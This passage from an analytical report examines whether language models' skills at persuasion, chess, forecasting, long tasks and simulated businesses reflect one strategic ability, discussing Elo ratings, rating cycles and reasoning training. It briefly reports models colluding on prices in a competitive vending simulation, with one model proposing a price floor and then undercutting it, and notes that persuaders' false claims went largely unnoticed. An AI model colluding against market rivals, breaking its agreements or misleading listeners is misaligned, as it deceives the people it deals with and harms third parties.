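Part of the gap between the models' persuasion and board-game results comes from the choice of opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the models with people, while most board-game studies use programs. Full-strength Stockfish beats every human, so losing to it doesn't show that a model plays worse than people do, and there is no perfect persuader to serve as an equivalent test. But the choice of opponent can't explain the whole gap, because the models in *SPIN-Bench* lost even to Stockfish at its weakest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than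 500 points below the median grandmaster on a human rating scale.

Mistakes also have very different consequences in the two kinds of task. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests on positions from ordinary human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a serious mistake (a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percent) 89 percent of the time. At this rate, a player would make four or five such mistakes in a 40-move game. In the persuasion experiments, a false claim did the persuader almost no harm, because listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A model that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong can therefore be an excellent persuader and a mediocre chess player, even if both tasks draw on the same ability.

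Another possibility is that models reason well enough but lose track of the board or fail to give a legal move. Yao and colleagues found that illegal moves were more common in chess than in simpler games, even though they gave models a list of legal moves. The GPT models tested in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) made more illegal moves as positions became less familiar. When the researchers excluded illegal moves, the models played decently in familiar positions. A chess score can therefore underestimate a model's ability to choose between moves if an illegal move counts as a loss.

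Illegal moves don't explain the results in *BotzoneBench*, however. Li and colleagues listed the legal moves at every turn, and the models consistently followed the rules but still lost. They may have misread the position, because the prompt showed the board as a grid of four-character codes, such as PWF1 for a white pawn that has already moved, which is very different from the notation in chess books. This could be one reason why Gemini 3 Pro lost every game to the level 1 program, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 2201 on a newer test. The reasoning setting may also have contributed, since the newer test used a high setting and Li and colleagues used the default.

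Bhaskar and colleagues' own chess model, QUEEN, offers a more direct test of how much the board's format matters. They connected a small language model to the neural network of a strong chess program, which supplies the position in a form the language model learns to read. After the first round of training in giving explanations, the combined system avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 percent of chess puzzles. When they gave the language model the board as text instead, the figure dropped to 9.7 percent. But the chess network also supplies much knowledge about good moves, so the drop can't be attributed to misreading alone.

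QUEEN also shows that skill at chess can be separate from skill at talking about it. After further training it reached a rating of 2697, nearly as high as the median grandmaster's. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61, although Sol's chess rating is more than 600 points lower. Another specialist model lost all 32 of its games but scored 4.94 for fluency. Sol may have favoured its own explanations, but that wouldn't account for the other model's fluency score. Because these specialists were built for chess, they show that the two skills can be separated, but not that they differ widely in general-purpose chatbots.

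### Whether the contrast holds for the models of late 2026

The old contrast between strong persuasion and weak board game play fits GPT-4o best. It was one of the six persuaders whose pooled results beat the experts, but in *SPIN-Bench* it lost every game against the chess and Connect Four programs and never got a draw at tic-tac-toe. The gap is smaller for the models of 2026 but still exists, at least in chess.

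It is much less clear whether the best persuaders of 2026 are also the best chess players. The persuasion experiments and the October chess ratings have no model in common, and neither includes GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the experiments, but Claude models do relatively badly at chess on Game Arena, which suggests the two skills may differ. However, Claude models do better at checkers there, so their weakness may be specific to chess and have little to do with a general difference between persuasion and board-game skill.

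## Whether forecasting and long-horizon planning go with skill at games

Forecasters, planners and poker players all work with incomplete information and find out later whether they were right. Predicting what a government will do in a trade dispute also resembles opponent modelling, because both require an accurate belief about someone else's choice. But a forecaster makes no moves and usually has no opponent who reacts, and many long-horizon planning tasks have no opponent either.

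### Forecasting and general capability

On ForecastBench, models estimate the probabilities of real events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) report in *ForecastBench-Sim* that ForecastBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.68 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) across 23 models. This equals the median correlation Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks from different categories, so forecasting seems to follow general capability about as closely as most other tests do.

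Lee and colleagues also built a forecasting test from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game's own software controls every civilisation. The table gives rank correlations for the yes-or-no questions.

| How far ahead | With the ECI (31 models) | With ForecastBench (30 models) |
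|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 150 turns | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 210 turns | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| All seven horizons together | 0.48 | 0.43 |

If forecasting were a skill of its own, these two forecasting tests should agree more than general capability predicts. Controlling for the ECI, the partial correlation between them is

(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16.

The same calculation gives 0.35 for forecasts 30 turns ahead. The three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, and the standard error is about 0.2, so neither result is clearly above zero. Careful reading may also explain part of the link with the ECI, which correlates at 0.55 with accuracy on questions whose answers are already in the report.

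The link may depend on what models have to forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the same game and historical measles counts to argue that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that, for the most distant turns, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below the forecasts' 10th percentile. A set of questions with more crashes could therefore rank the models differently.

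### Forecasting and advice in a strategy game

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting forecasting with play. It also used Freeciv, but recorded the hidden settings behind each civilisation, such as its aggressiveness. Eleven models forecast the game, ranked the civilisations by character, inferred hidden rules of the world and predicted the effects of edits such as destroying a city. The table gives each task's rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability.

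| Task | Whole map visible | One civilisation's view | Unfamiliar worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting quantities | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Forecasting events | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Ranking civilisations' traits | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Inferring the world's rules | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Predicting the size of an edit's effect | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Predicting its direction | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
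| Telling real edits from trivial ones | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Skill at forecasting goes with general capability here too, but skill at judging the civilisations' characters doesn't. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities with the whole map visible, but it scored slightly below chance at ranking traits. The several-skills view predicts this kind of split, since judging character is part of opponent modelling.

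The trait scores look too noisy to support that conclusion. With the whole map visible, models put pairs of civilisations in the right order only 50 to 56 percent of the time, and even a statistical method with privileged data reached only 59 percent. However, models that do well with the whole map visible also tend to do well in the unfamiliar worlds, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, calculated from the published figures. Noise alone therefore can't explain the near-zero correlation with general capability. The scoring rules might, because a predicted tie earns half credit and a missing answer earns nothing. A capable model that often predicted ties would score close to 50 percent in every setting.

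Li and colleagues also argue that their combined score measures forecasting in particular, because it correlates more strongly with real-world forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95) than with the general index (0.76). But in their own data, the general index correlates even more strongly with most of those leaderboards. Over the same five models, its correlation with FutureEval, a forecasting test from the prediction site Metaculus, is 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the combined score. The only exception is a comparison of three models. All the comparisons use very few models, and the larger ones include at least one much weaker model, which raises the correlations.

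Li and colleagues tested whether forecasting helps a player by having one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play with advice from each of four models, including a copy of itself. They compared the resulting plans with plans the player had reviewed alone. The percentages in the table show how far each adviser got from a simple baseline towards an estimated ceiling.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Traits and rules | Change in game score |
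|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | +0.19 |

The best forecaster gave the worst advice. The ranking on traits and rules exactly matches the ranking by game score. In one game, the player thought it was certain to lose cities, when the risk was conditional. Opus corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

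Four advisers would line up perfectly by luck one time in 24, and the uncertainty range for the association includes zero. The experiment also tested advice to a player rather than play itself, and the rivals were the game's built-in programs. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that forecasting scores can stand in for game skill, since extending a trend accurately doesn't require working out what a rival wants.

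### Long tasks and the general score

A common measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the general score behind the ECI predicts this time horizon. They fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 percent of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest.

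The predictions explained 85 percent of the variance in the remaining models' log time horizons (R² = 0.85), which implies a correlation of at least 0.92. On the fitted line, a model half a unit higher in capability, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1, can handle tasks about six times as long.

Most individual benchmarks predicted time horizons less well. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

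The test of the general score was probably small as well. Ho and colleagues had roughly 26 models with both measures, which leaves about ten for checking the predictions. The wide range of the models' release dates also raises the correlation, as it does for ordinary benchmarks. And METR's tasks are mostly software work without an opponent, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether models that can complete long tasks are also good at poker or bargaining.

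### An index with four axes

A version of the ECI from September 2026 treats long tasks as a partly separate skill. It gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability. With D as the benchmark's difficulty and g as the score from pure guessing, the expected score is

s = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D))).

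Its developers named each axis based on the benchmarks that fit it most closely. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers science exams and hard mathematics, and "agentic capabilities" covers long tasks such as software projects. The fourth axis, "legacy QA", consists mainly of old question-answering tests. None of the four is specific to play against opponents.

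The four-axis index predicts left-out scores much better than a single score does. But its test-takers include groups of people as well as models. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science exams very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't fit both patterns, so some of the improvement may come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

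The evidence for these particular axes is weaker than the evidence for having more than one. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis split between two different sets of axes. Assuming that human experts are at least as good as average people at every skill didn't resolve the split. The runs agreed on the axes only after the developers added an expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

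The separate axis doesn't contradict the result on time horizons, because a general score can predict distinct skills that rise together.

The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. That may suit many benchmarks, but in the used-car example, exact calculation did little to help a buyer with the wrong belief about sellers. The developers tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but the analysis gave no definite answer.

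### Simulated businesses

Simulated businesses are closer to games because some include other parties to bargain or compete with. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

Other business simulations demand different things. In YC-Bench, a simulated start-up, clients follow fixed rules and there is no negotiation with suppliers, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). *CEO-Bench* (2026) requires large investments that pay off much later, whereas in Vending-Bench, it says, models can build up profits fairly steadily. *CEO-Bench* also found that models did worse when run through the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so a business score depends on the surrounding software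 as well as the model.

As *AutoVend* (2026) explains, these tests score a model mainly on its accumulated financial result rather than on whether it completes a set goal. One model could earn its money by bargaining well and another by keeping its shelves full, and the final balance wouldn't show the difference.

Running a business for a year also gives a model many chances to learn from its results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learned this way when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. If all models share this weakness, it could lower their profits without changing their ranking.

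In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, models run rival vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, but Opus finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competing this way is much more like a mixed-motive game than running one machine alone, since the rivals can all gain from high prices but each can also gain by undercutting the others.

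### Three models on several tests

No published study seems to have correlated forecasting or long-horizon planning with play against opponents in the same models. The closest study for planning, by Yao and colleagues, tested the same models on planning puzzles and chess, but those puzzles are much shorter than a simulated year. The top of the ForecastBench leaderboard is little help for forecasting, because the leading entry's score doesn't belong to a single model. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes that entry as a system that searches for information and combines several models.

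*CivWorldBench* lists forecasting scores alongside the general index for the three models in the vending contest. According to Epoch AI, a score of 50 on ForecastBench's scale represents an uninformed guess, and 100 is perfect.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Artificial Analysis) | 45 | 39 | 44 |
| ForecastBench | 66.1–66.3 | 65.4–65.5 | 65.6 |
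| FutureEval | 15.8 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Competitive Vending-Bench | Highest balance | Lower | Lower |

Opus leads every row, but this doesn't show that forecasting and market competition draw on the same skill. Opus also leads on general capability, which could explain its lead in the other rows. Even if forecasting and competition were unrelated, the same model would come first in both one time in three by chance.

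Three models are too few to control for general capability. With three, a partial correlation is always +1 or −1, if it can be calculated at all, because removing the average and the part that general capability predicts leaves only one pattern of differences. The choice of game also matters, because Opus does much better at checkers than at chess on Game Arena. Adding checkers to the table would make a common skill look more likely, and adding chess would make it look less likely.

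The table can refute an extreme claim, such as that good forecasters always lose in competition, but it can't show how closely the two skills are related. If the true partial correlation were 0.44, as in the earlier example of a single strategic trait, researchers would need about 40 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Game Arena already rates 39 models, and researchers could give them the Freeciv questions and score the answers immediately, because the rest of each game has already been simulated.

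## Why a rating in one game does not predict skill outside it

Game Arena's ratings could supply the games part of such a study, but a rating by itself only summarises who beat whom at one game among one set of players.

### The opponents set the scale

A 200-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 76 percent against an opponent from the same pool. It doesn't show how well the leader would do at other tasks, or even how much better the leader plays. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a hypothetical model that beats another at coding contests 99.9 percent of the time. Its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it needn't be a thousand times better at coding, because a small but consistent advantage is enough to win almost every contest.

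A model's rating can also fall without the model playing worse. Suppose a model is rated 1700 in a pool that averages 1500. If the organisers replace the weakest entrants with stronger ones and reset the average to 1500, the model might drop to 1600.

### Points are worth more in some games than in others

Luck narrows the gaps between ratings. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) calculated Elo ratings for people from large records of results, including 4.25 million chess games and 191,704 two-player poker tournaments. The table covers players with at least 25 matches. The last column shows how many matches a player must play against an opponent rated one standard deviation lower to have a 75 percent chance of winning more than half.

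| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score with a lead of one standard deviation | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

A 100-point rating lead is ordinary in chess but very large in poker, where it is more than four standard deviations. Each poker match here is a whole tournament, played until one player has all the chips, so luck matters a great deal even over many hands.

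The spread in poker might also be narrow because the poker players were more alike in skill than the chess players. The third row avoids this problem because Duersch and colleagues took the chess records and replaced half of the results with random ones, so the players and their skills stayed the same. A player with a 200-point lead in ordinary chess should score 76 percent. If coin flips decide half of the games, the expected score drops to 63 percent, which corresponds to a 92-point lead.

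The standard deviation fell even further, to about a quarter of its original value. The rating method is probably part of the reason. For each game, the researchers chose the update constant K that predicted results best. Noisier results favour a smaller K, which keeps ratings closer to their starting point.

Frequent draws also shrink the rating gap between players. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched their program AlphaZero against the leading programs for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. The Elo formula gives it a lead of 100 points in chess and 402 in shogi, even though it lost games only in shogi. AlphaZero may have been further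 ahead in shogi, but the draws would have kept the chess gap small in any case.

Even within chess, two programs could score almost equally in games from the normal starting position but show a clear gap in games from unbalanced ones. Tournaments between programs often use unbalanced positions because the better program would otherwise draw almost every game with the worse one.

Averaging raw ratings across games would give chess far more weight than poker because of the units used, although the choice of unit does not affect a correlation. Luck also makes a rating less reliable, though playing more matches can offset this.

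Elo ratings are also a poor fit for bargaining. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that Elo is mostly a method for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. To rate negotiators with it, researchers have to call one side the winner. A negotiator who gets 6 out of 10 then wins, while one who gets 45 out of 100 loses, even though most people would rather have the 45.

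### When one number per player is not enough

Suppose Rosa always plays rock, Pavel always plays paper and Sam always plays scissors. Pavel beats Rosa, Rosa beats Sam and Sam beats Pavel, so each wins half of their matches if all pairs meet equally often. Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number, which here means all three ratings are equal. The formula then gives each player a 50 percent chance in every match, although the winner of each match is certain.

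Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use rock-paper-scissors to show that equal ratings can hide predictable matches. They also give the exact condition under which ratings can reproduce the true winning chances. If p(A,B) is the probability that A beats B, every three players must satisfy

log[p(A,B)/p(B,A)] + log[p(B,C)/p(C,B)] + log[p(C,A)/p(A,C)] = 0.

Under the Elo formula, the log-odds that one player beats another are proportional to the difference in their ratings. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so the log-odds for the three pairings must too. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 99 percent chance, the log-odds are about 4.6 per pairing (in natural logarithms) and add up to nearly 14.

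When strategies form a cycle, who ranks highest also depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the favourites win 99 percent of the time and Sue, who also always plays scissors, joins the pool. Rosa now has two easy opponents and Pavel has two difficult ones. Elo ratings fitted to these results put Rosa about 180 points ahead of Pavel, which implies that she has a 74 percent chance of beating him, although her real chance is 1 percent.

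Something similar could happen with language models, because developers often enter several related versions in the same pool. Game Arena has twelve Claude models. If they share a weakness, every new Claude model raises the ratings of the opponents that can exploit that weakness.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested Elo on a real cycle that earlier research had found among Go programs. The cycle consists of Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network, which judges positions, and the other a policy network, which proposes moves. Elo's predictions used ratings calculated from results among eight programs.

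| Match | First player's actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column uses an extended formula that gives each player two extra numbers, u and v, and adds uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ to the rating difference between players i and j. A closer fit is unsurprising with two more numbers per player. These numbers describe who beats whom but don't by themselves show who is better.

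How common such cycles are seems to depend on the players' strength. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues studied nine games, including Connect Four and a small version of Go. For most of these games, they created about a thousand search programs of varying strength. They then looked for a mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, set those programs aside as one cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster suggests that many programs of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

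The clusters were small among the strongest and weakest programs and largest in the middle, which is why the shape is compared to a spinning top. Studies of people found the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in human games from two chess websites. *JiangJun* (2023) counted them in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found most of them among players who win 40 to 60 percent of their games.

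Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, does not have this shape. Its clusters kept growing as the programs got stronger, because good players have to be unpredictable and so need to mix more and more plans.

Language models are still well below the best programs at chess, so they may be at the intermediate level of skill where cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) are most common and a single rating works worst. Bhaskar and colleagues rate their chess model QUEEN almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and convert that lead into an expected win rate of 94.6 percent. But both ratings come from games against the same eight chess programs, so the conversion assumes that QUEEN, Gemini and those programs don't form a cycle. In *GENSTRAT*'s betting games, the ratings predicted which language model would come out ahead in almost every pairing,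 so cycles may be a minor problem in practice, at least in pools with large differences in strength.

### Systems that play only one game

AlphaZero is the extreme case of a rating in one game that predicts nothing about skill in others. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and a search uses those estimates to choose a move. Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo at shogi in less than two.

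According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well, although the algorithm that trained it carried over to new games. If three networks, each trained on a different one of these games, competed in all three, each would win its own game and do badly at the others, so the correlations between the games would be negative.

AlphaZero shows that superhuman play in one game doesn't require a general strategic trait, but it is limited evidence about language models. Its three games have different boards and moves, so a chess network isn't set up to receive a Go position. A language model can read the rules of almost any game and attempt it, and any general ability it has can help. A high rating is better evidence of a player's other abilities when the player had no special training for the game, so QUEEN's chess rating is weaker evidence than Gemini's.

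Programs built to play many games are a fairer comparison. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018) collected nearly four million plays by 27 such programs in 108 small video games for *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*. None was a language model. Each program had 40 milliseconds to choose an action and could simulate what would happen next. The games were single-player, so the study used win rates and scores, not Elo ratings.

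The programs' win rates in most of the games were not highly correlated. The exceptions were three clusters, made up mostly of puzzle games that probably require planning far ahead. A program's success at one game therefore often did not predict its success at another well. Some of the correlations may be weak because nearly all of the programs won certain games and nearly all lost certain others, so their win rates in those games differed little.

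Measuring the same plays by points instead of wins gave a different result. Most games correlated positively, much like a positive manifold, in which all measures correlate positively with each other. But three clusters of games had strong negative correlations with nearly all the others. In those games, points come only near the end, so programs that chase immediate points would do badly at them and well at most of the others. The study therefore supports neither a single common ranking nor a set of unrelated skills, and the result depends on whether success is measured by wins or points.

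Stephenson and colleagues could also put almost any of the programs first by choosing the right set of games. How well an average over many games generalizes therefore depends on which games it includes.

### Openings, illegal moves and software

Language models may also play their first moves from memory, because chess games normally start from the same position and the internet is full of chess openings. The earlier finding that GPT models play worse in unfamiliar positions suggests that memory helps. *LLM CHESS* argues that live games reduce this advantage compared with fixed puzzles, because play soon reaches new positions, but it doesn't measure how much remains. Nobody seems to have worked out how many rating points models gain from remembered openings.

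A player can find well-known openings without memorizing them. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet it discovered the twelve most popular human openings during training. A better test of memorization would be to start some games from unusual positions and see whether the ranking changes.

Illegal moves can have a much larger effect. In *LLM CHESS*, a model forfeits the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action or takes ten turns without moving. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without reasoning training lost 71.9 percent of their games by forfeit and only 2.8 percent by checkmate. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of its 30 games, drew 5 and forfeited 18. It scored 32 percent across all 30 games and 79 percent across the 12 it finished. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 365 points, though the finished games may have been easier than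 the rest.

*ChessArena* (2025) found that models made illegal moves much more often without a list of the legal ones, and that several models, including GPT-4.1, often forfeited even with the list.

The software around the model also affects its score. In the standard *LLM CHESS* setup, a model has to request the board and the list of legal moves before it moves. *LLM CHESS* varied this setup for two models, with 30 games against the random opponent in each version. The last column converts the two scores into o4-mini's Elo lead over Grok 3 Mini.

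| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% | 93 |
| Earlier moves shown as well | 75.0% | 76.7% | 16 |
| Board in standard chess notation (FEN) | 63.3% | 95.0% | 417 |
| No list of legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% | 420 |
| Board and legal moves supplied, only the move to choose | 71.7% | 96.7% | 424 |

With so few games, each lead is uncertain by 100 points or more, but o4-mini's improvement from 73 to 97 percent is unlikely to be luck. Removing the list of legal moves seems to have hurt Grok and, if anything, helped o4-mini, so no single correction would make ratings from different setups comparable.

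### What a rating would need in order to predict

Poor reliability in poker, forfeits in chess and a lopsided pool are faults of particular ratings. They are consistent with a general strategic trait, which is supposed to explain what results in many games have in common. If every game had a loading of 0.6 on a common factor, one game's rating would correlate with that factor at 0.6, the average of four games' ratings at 0.83 and the average of ten at 0.92.

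When results from several games are combined, the faults of the individual games largely cancel out, provided those faults are unrelated. They may be related if the games all run on the same software, as *GENSTRAT*'s do. A rating meant to predict results elsewhere therefore needs games that differ in software as well as in luck, hidden information, communication and number of players.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest choosing games by how much information they give about which program is playing. Identifying one of 27 programs takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. They started with the most informative game, then repeatedly added the one that contributed the most new information. Four games supplied 4.23 bits and ten supplied 4.68. But a game can distinguish programs because of a quirk unrelated to strategy, and the best set of games depends on which programs are tested.

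Another approach is to let the results determine how much each game counts. Balduzzi and colleagues used Nash averaging to do this for 20 players on 54 Atari video games, giving weight to the games that are hardest for the best players. Human performance then tied with the best programs, whereas earlier comparisons had suggested that the programs were better. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the result may rest on just a few games and that researchers can't give extra weight to the games they consider important. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes an alternative that counts the ranking of players in each game as a vote, so differences in units no longer matter.

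Fixed reference opponents solve much of the pool problem. *LLM CHESS* used a chess program with adjustable strength, set its weakest level at a rating of 250 and added 125 points for each level above it. A model's rating R is then the value that satisfies

Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ(R)) = 0,

where Sᵢ is the model's result in game i and Eᵢ(R) is the score the Elo formula predicts against that level. Other language models can join or leave without changing R. The reference opponents should play in different styles, though, or a model may get a high rating by happening to suit one of them.

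Ratings also need to be based on enough games. Bhaskar and colleagues based each rating on 32 games, which gives a standard error of at least 61 points by the formula *LLM CHESS* uses for its margins of error. QUEEN's rating dropped from 2539 to 2434 between two rounds of training before rising again, and a drop of that size could easily be noise.

The last requirement is a test on games that played no part in the rating. The competition behind the 108 video games uses ten games a year that neither the developers nor their programs have access to beforehand. A similar test for language models should record its predictions before play begins, as *GENSTRAT* did. It should also compare them with predictions from an ordinary benchmark, since even chess results in *LLM CHESS* have a moderate positive correlation with scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

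## Whether reasoning training raises every strategic skill

Models that differ at chess also differ in size, age, developer and training data, so a correlation between chess and coding scores doesn't show what links them. Training experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing about a model and comparing it with the original. If one trait underlies all strategic tasks, training that strengthens it through one task should improve performance on the others.

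In the one-factor equation, xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ, raising f by one unit raises each score by that test's loading. With the illustrative loadings of 0.9 for chess and 0.7 for bargaining, chess training that worked by raising f would raise the bargaining score about 78% as much as the chess score. Training that raised only e, the part specific to chess, would not change the bargaining score.

Gains across many tasks after reasoning training are good evidence that the tasks share something, even if only the habit of answering in the right format. If gains in one game don't transfer to other tasks, that is weaker evidence against a common trait, because the training may have taught tricks specific to that game without improving the trait.

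### Longer reasoning and reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. They learn this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. The simplest way to see what the reasoning adds is to vary only how much the same model may reason. *GENSTRAT* tested four models at low and high reasoning effort against the same opponents on the same deals, which gave 260 matched pairs of results.

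The high-effort version won more chips in all four cases. The gain ranged from 0.06 chips a game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only the latter was statistically significant. It was slightly larger than the gap between those two models in the tournament. The other three models may also have had real gains that the experiment was too small to detect, since it had only about 65 pairs per model (260 in total) and much of the result of a single deal is luck. All the games were betting games without talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer thinking helps in negotiation.

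DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its ordinary chatbot v3 on the same base model, so the two are a nearly matched pair. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked both to estimate the outcomes of 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new, before any play. The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. The estimates from v3 explained 35 percent of the variance in those results when it answered at once and 40 percent when prompted to reason first. R1's estimates explained 43 percent, which is within the error of v3's second figure.

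OpenAI's models improved far more, from 50 percent for o1 to 71 for o3 and 82 for GPT-5, compared with 62 for people, but these models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training. GPT-5's estimates were also further from people's than o3's were, and Collins and colleagues found it hard to make GPT-5 judge games as a novice would. A player who can't imagine a novice's view may misjudge a novice opponent, but the study tested judgements about games, not play.

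*LMGAME-BENCH* covers more kinds of games, but its models aren't matched pairs. The table gives average scores calculated from the published results for models run with software that describes the screen.

| Game | Random play | Four ordinary models | Reasoning models (nine, or six in Super Mario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 13.2 | 22.8 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 141.0 | 364.2 |
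| Ace Attorney | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | 106.7 | 116.9 |
| Super Mario Bros | 987 | 1,728 | 1,677 |

The difference is clearest in Sokoban, where every reasoning model solved something and no non-reasoning model did. Super Mario scores vary too much between runs to show a gain. The standard deviation across GPT-4.1's three runs was 1,778 points, more than twice the gap between the average model and random play. In Ace Attorney, the game with the most dialogue, the reasoning models did better on average, but three of the nine scored zero.

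Fewer comparisons cover games in which opponents talk. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o at chess but worse at Diplomacy with negotiation. We would expect this if reasoning training improved calculation and not persuasion, but results from two models in a few games are not enough to establish it.

### Training on puzzles and small games

*LMGAME-BENCH* also reports a training experiment. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a simple version of Sokoban and another on a tiny version of Tetris. They then tested both on other tasks, including Blocksworld (stacking blocks in a required order), WebShop (finding products in a simulated online shop), school maths problems and database queries.

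| Test | Before | After Sokoban training | After Tetris training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

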